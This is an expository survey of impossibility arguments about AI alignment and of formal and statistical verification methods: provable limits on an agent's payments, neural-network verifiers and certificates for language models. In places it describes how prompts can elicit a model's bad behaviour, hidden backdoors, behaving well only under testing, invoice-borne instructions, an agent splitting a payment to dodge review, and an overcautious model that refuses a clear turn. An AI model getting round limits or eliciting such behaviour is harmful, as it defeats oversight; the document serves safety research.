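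However, the proof shows hardness only for tolerances below 2^−m, because if the formula is ever false, the policy is only guaranteed to fail on one of its 2^m inputs. Yao says that high-stakes systems need error rates of about one in a billion, and that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^−m shrinks as systems get more complex, and at m = 30 it is already below one in a billion. A tester can check tolerances above 2^−m by random sampling. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however large m is.

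Yao replies that average error rates offer little reassurance, because a capable AI may seek out edge cases, or behave well in testing and badly afterwards. This is a serious objection to sampling, and the reason people want proofs. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular system has such edge cases, and many individual systems are easy to check even though the problem is hard in the worst case. For example, if a system always becomes less willing to pay as the amount requested rises, a single request for £100.01 is enough to test whether it will pay anything above £100.

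Other hardness results have the same limit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that verifying simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks and even harder for one type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The paper uses these proofs to argue against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but grants that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. Gumbau Mezquita uses complexity theory to derive a trilemma like Agarwal's, in which no general verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, even for finite systems. The derivation assumes that certain complexity classes differ, which almost everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved.

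Some impossibility claims are much stronger than their mathematics supports. Yao argues that a cryptographic backdoor, a bad behaviour hidden behind a secret key, would survive any alignment method that preserves a model's capability and would make the model intractable to check. His example acts catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. A backdoor triggered by only one secret input would be a better example. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) calls automated safety verification impossible and interpretability research "self-defeating", yet Agarwal's toy experiment used an automated method to certify a network on part of its inputs.

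### Prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour

Even if a model behaves well in ordinary use, someone may find a prompt that makes it behave badly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about when such a prompt must exist. They represent the model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

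$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad component still behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and that the model's weights don't change after training. It also assumes that the two components write differently enough to tell apart, by at least β per sentence on a standard statistical measure. Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the bad component's (on a scale from −1 to 1), and its length in sentences is

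$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The theorem holds because the model treats a prompt as evidence about which component it is continuing, and enough evidence overcomes any starting weight above zero. The prompt can be short because the length required grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. With ε = 0.1 and β = 5, the low end of what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models, the formula gives 3.5 sentences when α is one in a million and 6.3 when α is one in a trillion. Training that makes the bad component a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the required prompt.

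The paper's abstract states the result more broadly than the theorem proves, applying it to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. A model that makes a random slip in one reply per million, whatever the prompt, has a non-zero probability of behaving badly, but no prompt makes a slip more likely. The theorem needs a component that stays bad, and it is an open question how well this describes real models. Wolf et al. tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. They couldn't extract its true components, so they used a copy tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. The original model's behaviour deteriorated roughly as the theory predicts.

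Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-aligned model in theory. But the limit would have to be tight, because at β = 5, the theorem would cover prompts of 100 sentences unless α were below about 1 in 10^215. They also conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, because their estimate of β was about five times higher for the trained model than for the version without it.

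Later theory has paid more attention to average behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best trade-off between a model's score on a measure of human preferences and how far it departs from the original model. In its experiments, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to this optimum. Wolf et al.'s theorem also covers best-of-n, and at β = 5, choosing among 1,000 answers adds only about 1.4 sentences to the attack prompt length in their formula. A method can therefore be nearly optimal on average and still offer little protection against an attacker.

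In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the filters that developers put around a model. He assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts and that a checker accepts a statement about them only when it comes with a valid proof. His theorem states that for any such checker, there is a true statement that it can't verify with any proof. He concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

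This doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is that every program that outputs a forbidden prompt x is longer than n. The theorem's proof uses a short program that searches for a prompt with a proof of this statement and then prints that prompt. If the search succeeded, a short program would have printed something that only long programs can print, so for large n no such proof exists. But a filter can block x without determining how long a program must be to print it. For example, if the policy forbids every prompt containing the word "refund", a simple text search catches all of them, even though the theorem is still true.

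Vassilev also gives a version for models that accept prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement about x is false for all those prompts. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't verify a false statement, even though the theorem requires a true one. His informal reasoning is more persuasive. Filters have finitely many rules, but the same request can be worded in endless ways, so a filter that has to judge meaning will probably miss something. He recommends updating the rules as new attacks appear.

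### Behaviour that nobody can foresee

The prediction argument holds that nobody can foresee what a sufficiently advanced AI will do, so nobody can set limits on its effects. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict them all.

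Safety rarely depends on predicting every decision. People trust a calculator to multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly, even though hardly anyone can predict the answer without working it out. Yampolskiy himself notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves but did expect it to try to win. Establishing an upper limit on what a system can do is much easier than predicting its behavior. If the chess computer can only move pieces through an interface that rejects illegal moves, for example, its developers can be certain that it will never make an illegal one.

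Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar criticism in their survey two years later. They note that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof and also allows for statistical prediction. In the original paper, Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible but that people can still aim for safer AI. The claim of impossibility goes too far, because a system can surprise people with every decision and still never harm them.

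*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a blog post, argues that alignment depends on prediction. If an AI's values are its tendencies to act, knowing its values means predicting its actions. If the AI learned its values from data, developers have to run it or predict it to find out what it learned. They could avoid this only by building the values in directly, which the post calls a technological fantasy. The post then uses the halting problem to argue that prediction may be impossible. One objection is that people can build reliable calculators even though no algorithm can recognise all of them. The post's answer is that anyone who claims an AI is safe must at least show that it won't run arbitrary programs. The refund limit doesn't need this proof, because it holds whatever programs the model runs.

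The post is more convincing when it argues that, without some way to predict behaviour, nobody can know whether the effects of training with human feedback will carry over to situations where safety matters. Commenters replied that they had given up on guarantees long ago. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because even reasonable confidence requires evidence that good behaviour in testing will continue in use.

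### What each argument rules out

Most of these arguments, where they work, rule out only perfect alignment. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent a model from avoiding what nearly everyone rejects, and Yampolskiy's proof applies only to someone who needs to foresee every decision. The coNP result makes it hard to certify arbitrary policies at extremely small error rates, but a policy that nobody can certify could still be perfectly safe. The measure-zero theorem doesn't show that even perfect alignment is impossible.

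A model could be good enough if its failures were rare and mild enough for people to accept. Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that if real models contain persistent bad components and attackers can write long prompts, failures that are rare in ordinary use would be easy to cause on purpose, making this standard harder to meet. Even without an attacker, a model may fall short because its good behaviour in training may not carry over to use. Nayebi's results matter to anyone who wants a model to be approximately right about many objectives for very many people, but much less to a single shop.

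A context-specific proof avoids some of these problems but not others. The shop still has to choose its rule, and it may choose a bad one, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. A proof about what a large network does on every input faces the same worst-case hardness as a proof of general alignment, however narrow the property, but a proof about a few lines of payment code does not. The refund limit also holds against any prompt, but a promise that the assistant will never insult a customer depends on what the model says, so Wolf et al.'s theorem could apply to it.

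Brcic and Yampolskiy also argue that nobody can get a 100% guarantee of safety, partly because AI systems run in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, though they think probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Their argument applies to both goals, since even the proof about the refund limit assumes that the shop's computers execute the code as written.

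## Stating the context and the property to be proved

Before anyone can prove that a system is safe in its deployment context, someone has to work out what could go wrong, specify the conditions of use, choose a property that rules out the harm, and write the conditions and the property in a formal language. If the shop forgets at the first step that its assistant can also issue gift cards, the assistant could still give gift cards away even if the proof about refunds is correct.

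*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes through the steps for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacked the system, and moving the meeting and telling colleagues about the change were both sensible.

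Doshi et al. look for such hazards in advance using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers apply to aircraft and other high-risk systems. The engineers list everyone the system affects, what each values, and the loss that corresponds to each value. The user values privacy, for example, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. The engineers then look for behaviour of the agent that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. One requirement for the calendar agent is that its emails contain only the essential details of an event, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it.

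No program can check a word like "essential", so Doshi et al. replaced the requirement with a rule about data. The rule treats event details as private from people who aren't attending, and anything derived from private information as at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. They modelled the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and had its analyser search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rule and found none with it.

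The rule doesn't cover the whole requirement, though. If the user tells the agent in chat that he has a hospital appointment, his remark isn't an event detail, so the rule as written protects it only if he labels it private.

Listing hazards can also produce far more requirements than anyone can formalise. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, ran an automated version of STPA, with GPT-5 as the analyst, on an assistant for electronic medical records. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and they kept a random sample of 205 to work on. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to hazard analysis by language models and finds problems with the analysis itself, including a tampered system description that steers it and a report that goes out while validation errors remain. The method also does not prove that the list is complete, however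 long it is.

### Conditions of use

In car engineering, a self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. The definition comes from SAE International, an engineering association. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adds that the conditions may restrict, for example, the surroundings, the region, the time of day, and the traffic or type of road. Aircraft manuals similarly set limits on speed, weight and altitude, and state whether the aircraft may fly in icing conditions.

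According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, once engineers have written down the domain, they must show that the car drives safely within it, detects when its conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver. If they can't show that the car is safe enough within the domain, they may have to narrow it. BSI (2023) also has a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real-world conditions where people will deploy the car, because these may include conditions it wasn't designed for.

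ISO (2023), the standard for describing these domains, applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, where the car drives itself only under certain conditions. A level 5 car is supposed to drive everywhere, so its domain is unlimited. A general-purpose chatbot's domain is similarly unlimited, while the calendar agent is closer to a shuttle bus on a fixed route.

Some of this applies directly to language-model agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes an agent's domain along five dimensions, including permissions, social context, and physical surroundings. For example, a hospital robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it, but if it does, the guarantees no longer apply. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) bounds an agent by the knowledge it works from, the tools it can use, and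 the checks and approvals its actions must pass.

The analogy is weakest for text. A car can measure rain, but an agent that reads email can't reliably detect when a message falls outside "ordinary correspondence from suppliers". Unlike rain, text can also be written to deceive, and a criminal will try to make such a message look ordinary. A condition on the text is therefore a poor basis for a proof. It is safer to put the conditions on things that ordinary software controls, such as tools and permissions, and to assume that the text could be anything.

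### An invented example: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The company fears that the agent will send money to a criminal, or far too much money to anyone. It therefore limits the agent to payees on an approved list, £5,000 per payment, and 20 payments a day.

Let the agent's payments on some day be numbered 1 to n. Write r_i for the bank account that receives payment i, a_i for its amount in pounds, and L for the approved list. The property is:

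$$n \le 20 \quad\text{and}\quad \forall i \in \{1,\dots,n\}:\ r_i \in L \ \text{ and } \ 0 < a_i \le 5000$$

The most that can leave the account in a day follows by multiplication:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \;\le\; 5000\,n \;\le\; 5000 \times 20 = 100{,}000$$

The company can claim this only under certain conditions:

- Every payment from the account goes through the program that enforces the limits, so nobody has set up a direct debit on the side.
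- The agent can't edit the approved list or reset the payment counter.
- The bank makes each payment once, for the amount requested, in pounds.

Like the refund limit, these conditions don't refer to how the model works or what an invoice says, so the limits hold even if an invoice contains hidden instructions and the model obeys them.

Even such a simple rule can contain mistakes. If "day" means a calendar day, the agent can make 20 payments just before midnight and 20 just after, and £200,000 leaves the account within minutes. Counting the payments made in the previous 24 hours fixes this. The list also has to contain bank account numbers. If it contains only names, a criminal can pose as an approved supplier, write "we have changed our bank", and collect the money without the agent breaking the rule.

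The company would prefer to state a different property, that the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice. But suppose an approved supplier bills the company for £3,000 worth of paper, and the invoice and the company's records are the same whether the paper arrived or the supplier never sent it. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so, as with the phishing emails, it could be certain to refuse every fraudulent invoice only by refusing nearly all the honest ones too.

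The company could give the system more information, for example by requiring a signed delivery note. The company could then prove that the agent pays only when there is a delivery note on record. This property is useful, but someone in the warehouse can still sign for paper that never came. The payment limits cap losses at £100,000 a day however dishonest the suppliers are, but the agent could still lose that amount every working day, or £500,000 a week.

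### Actions, content and effects

The payment limits concern the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls. Engineers can state such properties exactly because software already represents each call as data, with a payee, an amount and a time.

Hong and colleagues measured how many of the rules people set for agents can be enforced by ordinary code. They took rules from two published benchmarks, for customer service and in-car voice assistants, and used language models to help write a third set, for medical records. After leaving out statements that weren't rules for the agent, they judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as comparing the details of a tool call with a database or asking the user to confirm.

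This doesn't mean that 74% of what people want from agents can be stated exactly. Hong et al. picked the two benchmarks because their rules were precise, and asked the model for verifiable rules for the third set. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 61% gave the agent no rules at all, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing "unsafe" requests. All five benchmarks with precise general rules were for agents with a narrow job. But Hong et al. regard 74% as a lower bound, since there may be methods of enforcement they didn't consider.

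The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Some become enforceable if the company accepts a different rule. One benchmark tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong et al. suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it keeps the tool blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like compensation, please", and it doesn't stop the agent from promising him money in a message.

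Most properties of content, such as truthfulness or the absence of manipulation, have no agreed formal statement, though a few are easy to state. When the invoice agent emails a supplier, for example, a program can check that the amount in the email matches the invoice. But whether the email honestly explains why the payment is late depends on what the words mean and what happened. Similarly, "This offer ends tonight" can helpfully inform a reader or pressure them, depending on whether it is true and who the reader is.

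Engineers who need a formal statement anyway tend to use a stand-in. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao defines a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers as "truthful" if it passes two checks. Its data must have a certificate of accuracy, and its search must score above 0.90 on a standard measure of how often it finds the relevant documents. A chatbot could pass both checks and still misquote the right document.

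People are sometimes inconsistent even in their own judgments about content. Hong et al. tried to recover the privacy rules behind a benchmark for sales software. They found that the correct response was to refuse one question about whether a potential customer was qualified but to answer another that was nearly identical, so no consistent rule fits both.

Other properties concern what happens in the world after the agent acts. Whether Bob turns up at 3 p.m. is one example, whereas whether the calendar agent emails him about the new time is a property of its actions. The company may also want to know that no supplier will go bankrupt because the agent paid late. Proving that would require a world model that describes the suppliers' finances, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. "Never pay a fraudulent invoice" belongs here too, although it is worded as a rule about actions,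 because whether a payment breaks it depends on facts outside the system.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification can be too weak. If the company limits each payment to £5,000 but forgets to limit the number of payments, the agent can empty the account £5,000 at a time without violating the specification.

A theorem about a system can also be true only because it never applies. This would happen if the company's theorem covered only invoices with a purchase-order number and none of its suppliers used those numbers. Combining rules can have a similar effect. Doshi et al. require the calendar agent to email the attendees after every change, and mention that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the events. An agent that has to list the events to find a clash could then obey both rules only by leaving the clash unresolved.

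In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are in specifications of small Java programs. Each specification consists of preconditions, which define the inputs the program accepts, and postconditions, which define what must be true of its result. One program swaps upper and lower case and leaves every other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it that allows any lower-case letter to become any capital, so a program that turned them all into Q would satisfy it. The precondition was also too strict, because it excluded inputs like "+" that the program handles correctly. The verifier, the software that checks the proof, still accepted the specification.

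Misu et al. collected 14,936 specifications that the verifier had accepted, most of them written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, often because the model had returned the program without a specification. Only 35.6% passed at least three-quarters of the checks on both correct and wrong results. This measure is rough, since it matched the overall judgement of two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications, but the gap between how many specifications the verifier accepted and how many were useful is much too large for that to explain.

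The clearest case of empty specifications came from Houdini, an older tool with no language model. It starts with a large set of candidate statements and discards those the verifier can refute. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini had the best pass rate in the study, 94.2% on one of the two sets of programs. But in 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the preconditions ruled out every valid input.

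Engineers can guard against this by checking that at least one real case meets all the conditions, for example by running a genuine £200 invoice through the payment system. It is harder to catch a specification that follows the text of a rule but misses its purpose. Perhaps the company set the £5,000 limit so that a manager would look at large bills. An agent that pays a £20,000 bill in four equal parts stays within the limit and satisfies the formal specification, but no manager looks at the bill. Only someone who knows why the limit exists would notice the problem.

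### Specifications written by language models

Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have begun to use language models to translate natural-language text into them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that this translation has no formal guarantee, because the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition.

A model given the program as well as the requirement may also describe what the program does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models the requirements of programming-contest problems together with 903 faulty solutions, without mentioning the faults. Only about a quarter of each model's specifications were classified as faithful to the requirements. The true share may be higher, because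 the automatic classification couldn't place many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. The models also ran with thinking mode switched off.

Most of the bad specifications did no harm, because the faulty program failed verification anyway. The dangerous outcome, a faulty program that passes, occurred for 33 of the 903 programs (3.7%) with GPT-5.5 and 83 (9.2%) with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Wang et al. classed the specification as misled by the code in 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases and as too weak in the other six. If the invoice company's code accidentally allowed 21 payments a day, a misled model would write "at most 21" and the proof would succeed.

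One remedy is to have the model work out the specification from the requirement before it looks at the code. Wang et al. tried this and added rounds of revision, which together raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%. Tests seem to help more. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs. The tests included deliberately wrong results, and if the verifier accepted one, the model had to try again. This exposed postconditions that were too weak in programs that had passed verification. Misu and colleagues gave a coding agent, Codex, scores from similar tests, and the share of programs with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one set and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. The final scores came from tests the agent hadn't seen.

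Rules about who may do what are closer to the rules needed for an agent's permissions. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model translate 372 such rules from English into code that a widely used permission system can run. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations compiled and passed the style checks and tests. The share rose to 50.3% when the model first had to identify the person, action, resource and conditions, and software checked each stage. Many of the errors would be hard to spot because the code runs normally. For example, "the assigned nurse" may become any nurse, and a condition such as "for their team" may disappear. With the single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something came out wrong.

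Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report a much better figure in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, where they judged the rules their system extracted to be faithful for 95.7% of 714 sentences. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy required finished code that passed every check, while Habib et al. checked each rule's meaning against its sentence. The model in Habib et al.'s system only fills in a fixed form, which an ordinary program converts into the policy.

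To catch the remaining errors, Habib et al.'s system translates each rule back into English and asks a language model whether the original sentence means the same thing. This check flagged about 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. In an earlier system, tests of whether a policy was well formed caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning that the researchers had planted. Missing five wrong rules out of 714 may be acceptable in an office, but an attacker could get in through a single rule that wrongly grants access.

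Even a faithful rule can lose its meaning when the policy is exported. Habib and colleagues export to a language that can't express conditions, so the conditions become comments that the computer ignores. "Students may register until registration closes" would become permission to register at any time. Habib and colleagues also tested a stricter version that leaves out every permission with a condition, under which the students could never register.

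## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Ordinary code can enforce the payment limits described in the last section, whatever the model does. But some properties depend on what the network computes, such as whether a car's vision system still recognises a stop sign when the light changes a little. Proving these properties requires analysing the network's calculations.

Proving properties of a neural network is possible in principle because anyone who has the network's parameters can write out its whole calculation. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and passes the total through a ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. A proof shows that the output stays within some limit for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel.

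### A small example

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

The quickest method bounds each layer in turn. The total x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same bounds hold for x₁ − x₂ and h₂. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 2, which doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.5.

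The bound is too loose because the method doesn't account for both units having the same inputs. h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, so they can't reach 1 at the same time.

Case splitting takes account of this. Each ReLU either passes its total on ("active") or outputs zero ("inactive"), and once those choices are fixed, y is a simple linear formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest possible y |
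|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1. Splitting therefore proves the property, which layer-by-layer bounds don't do.

The trouble with splitting is the number of cases. Two ReLUs give four, and 300 ReLUs give up to 2^300, or about 10^90. Verification tools therefore look for bounds that are tighter than the first method's but cheaper than a full split. One option is to bound each ReLU by a straight line. When a total z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so:

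$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

This keeps track of x₂ long enough for it to cancel, and the resulting bound is just tight enough to prove the property without splitting. Although y is also at most 1.2, the bound is too loose to prove it. To prove it, a tool would split one ReLU and compute new bounds for each half.

### Collision-avoidance networks

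In an early success, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for aircraft hardware. The prototype's 45 small networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which described the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

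Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. It delays splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases by letting the ReLU's output temporarily not match its input, then repairing the mismatch. It splits a ReLU only after five repairs. Katz et al. found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to eliminate all the others.

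One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved one version of this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of about three and a half hours. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

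Some properties turned out to be false. Reluplex found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz et al. wrote that retraining would address this. A different property failed on 35 networks. People later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so the specification was wrong.

These proofs cover only the network's advice. Katz and colleagues left open whether following that advice prevents collisions. The answer depends on how real aircraft move, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection that the world is partly unknown applies. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the results against rounding errors.

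### Larger networks

The tools have become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that included the collision-avoidance properties and allowed 116 seconds for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like the one above with case splitting, and runs on graphics processors. On the contest's regular track, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082.

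The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The task was to prove that its answer stays the same under small changes to its input, affecting anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The published counts of proved properties cover only the regular track, which didn't include this network, so they don't show how many properties the tools proved for it.

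The regular track had networks with up to 68 million parameters, but the largest networks had only two to five inputs, so the input regions a proof had to cover had few dimensions. Networks that took whole images were smaller. One set, for indoor robots, had up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs. The property to be proved was that the network still recognises an object after the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

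The transformers behind most language models are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. One benchmark in the contest consisted of two transformers that classify images, each with at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some of the contest's image-generating networks also contained transformers. These networks had at least 500,000 parameters but only five inputs.

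Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, has about 500 times as many parameters as the contest's largest network and roughly a million times as many as either of the two image-classifying transformers. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. Nearly all of the contest's properties say that an output stays within a range, or that a label stays the same after a small change to the input. Nobody has stated "never manipulates the user" as exactly, and a user can type a completely new prompt instead of slightly changing an old one. Somani's 2026 proof about quotation marks concerns a language model, but it covers only one circuit and 1,280 prompts.

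The contest included one benchmark on text. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around the rewordings of each question. The tools had to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so the guarantee doesn't apply if that model puts an unusual rewording outside the box.

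Verification tools can be wrong. The runner-up gave five incorrect or incomplete answers on the regular track under the stricter scoring rule, another leading tool gave two, and the winner gave none. The organisers also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Kaulen et al. would eventually like tools to output a proof that other software can check, so that people wouldn't have to trust the tool.

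### What a run without failures proves

When a network is too large to verify, people can still measure how often it fails. Suppose each trial fails with probability p. The probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is 5% when:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For example, 200 trials without a failure support a rate below about 1.5%.

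To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial takes a minute, they would take 5.7 years on one machine, or a day on about 2,100 machines, which a large company can afford. Judging the results is harder, because a person who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million, and a new version of the model would need a new set of trials.

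An automatic judge is cheaper, but if it misses half of the failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures is about 6/n instead of 3/n. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing three million rewordings of the same ten questions provides very little evidence about how the model handles other questions.

Some methods need fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a substitute distribution and corrects for the difference. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely in the substitute as in the real model counts for only a thousandth. A small sample can then include rare harms, but the estimate may be far too low if the substitute hardly ever produces some kind of harm. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't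 reason before they answer.

Safety guarantees weaken as conversations get longer. If we know only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before it, the guaranteed probability that all of 100 turns are safe is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar parts of conversations and modelling how the safety margin changes from turn to turn.

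### Statistical certificates for language models

A statistical certificate gives a range that, with a stated confidence, contains the probability of some behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced a programming language for describing such distributions. In one example, they sampled 200 simulated driving scenes for each kind of weather, showed each scene to a model that reads images, and asked it whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes.

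At 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL was right between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather, but only between 3% and 10% of the time in heavy rain. Chaudhary et al. call its answers unsafe, although refusing to turn when the way is clear is mostly overcautious. Another model, Llava, made more dangerous errors. When asked whether the car needed to stop, it was right only 19% to 30% of the time in clear weather, and in at least one scene it advised driving on towards a barrier.

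C3LLM, introduced in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to conversations about catastrophic harm. It links harmful questions of similar meaning in a graph and draws random sequences of questions from it. In the adaptive version, the next question moves away from the harmful goal if the model refuses and towards it if the model complies. The certificate bounds the probability that a conversation drawn this way produces a catastrophic response. For the worst model, the lower bound was as high as 70%.

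This is strong evidence that the model was unsafe against persistent questioners, but it doesn't measure the rate for ordinary users, who don't pick their questions this way. An attacker may succeed more often, since he can search for the sequence that works best instead of drawing one at random.

For a single prompt, BEAVER bounds, without sampling, the probability that a language model's reply has some property that a program can check. The model writes one token at a time and gives a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the possible replies as a tree, starting with the most likely. Suppose someone asks for a private email address, and BEAVER has found refusals that make up 70% of the probability and leaks that make up 20%. The remaining 10% could be either, so the model keeps the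 address private with a probability between 70% and 80%, and exploring more of the tree narrows that range.

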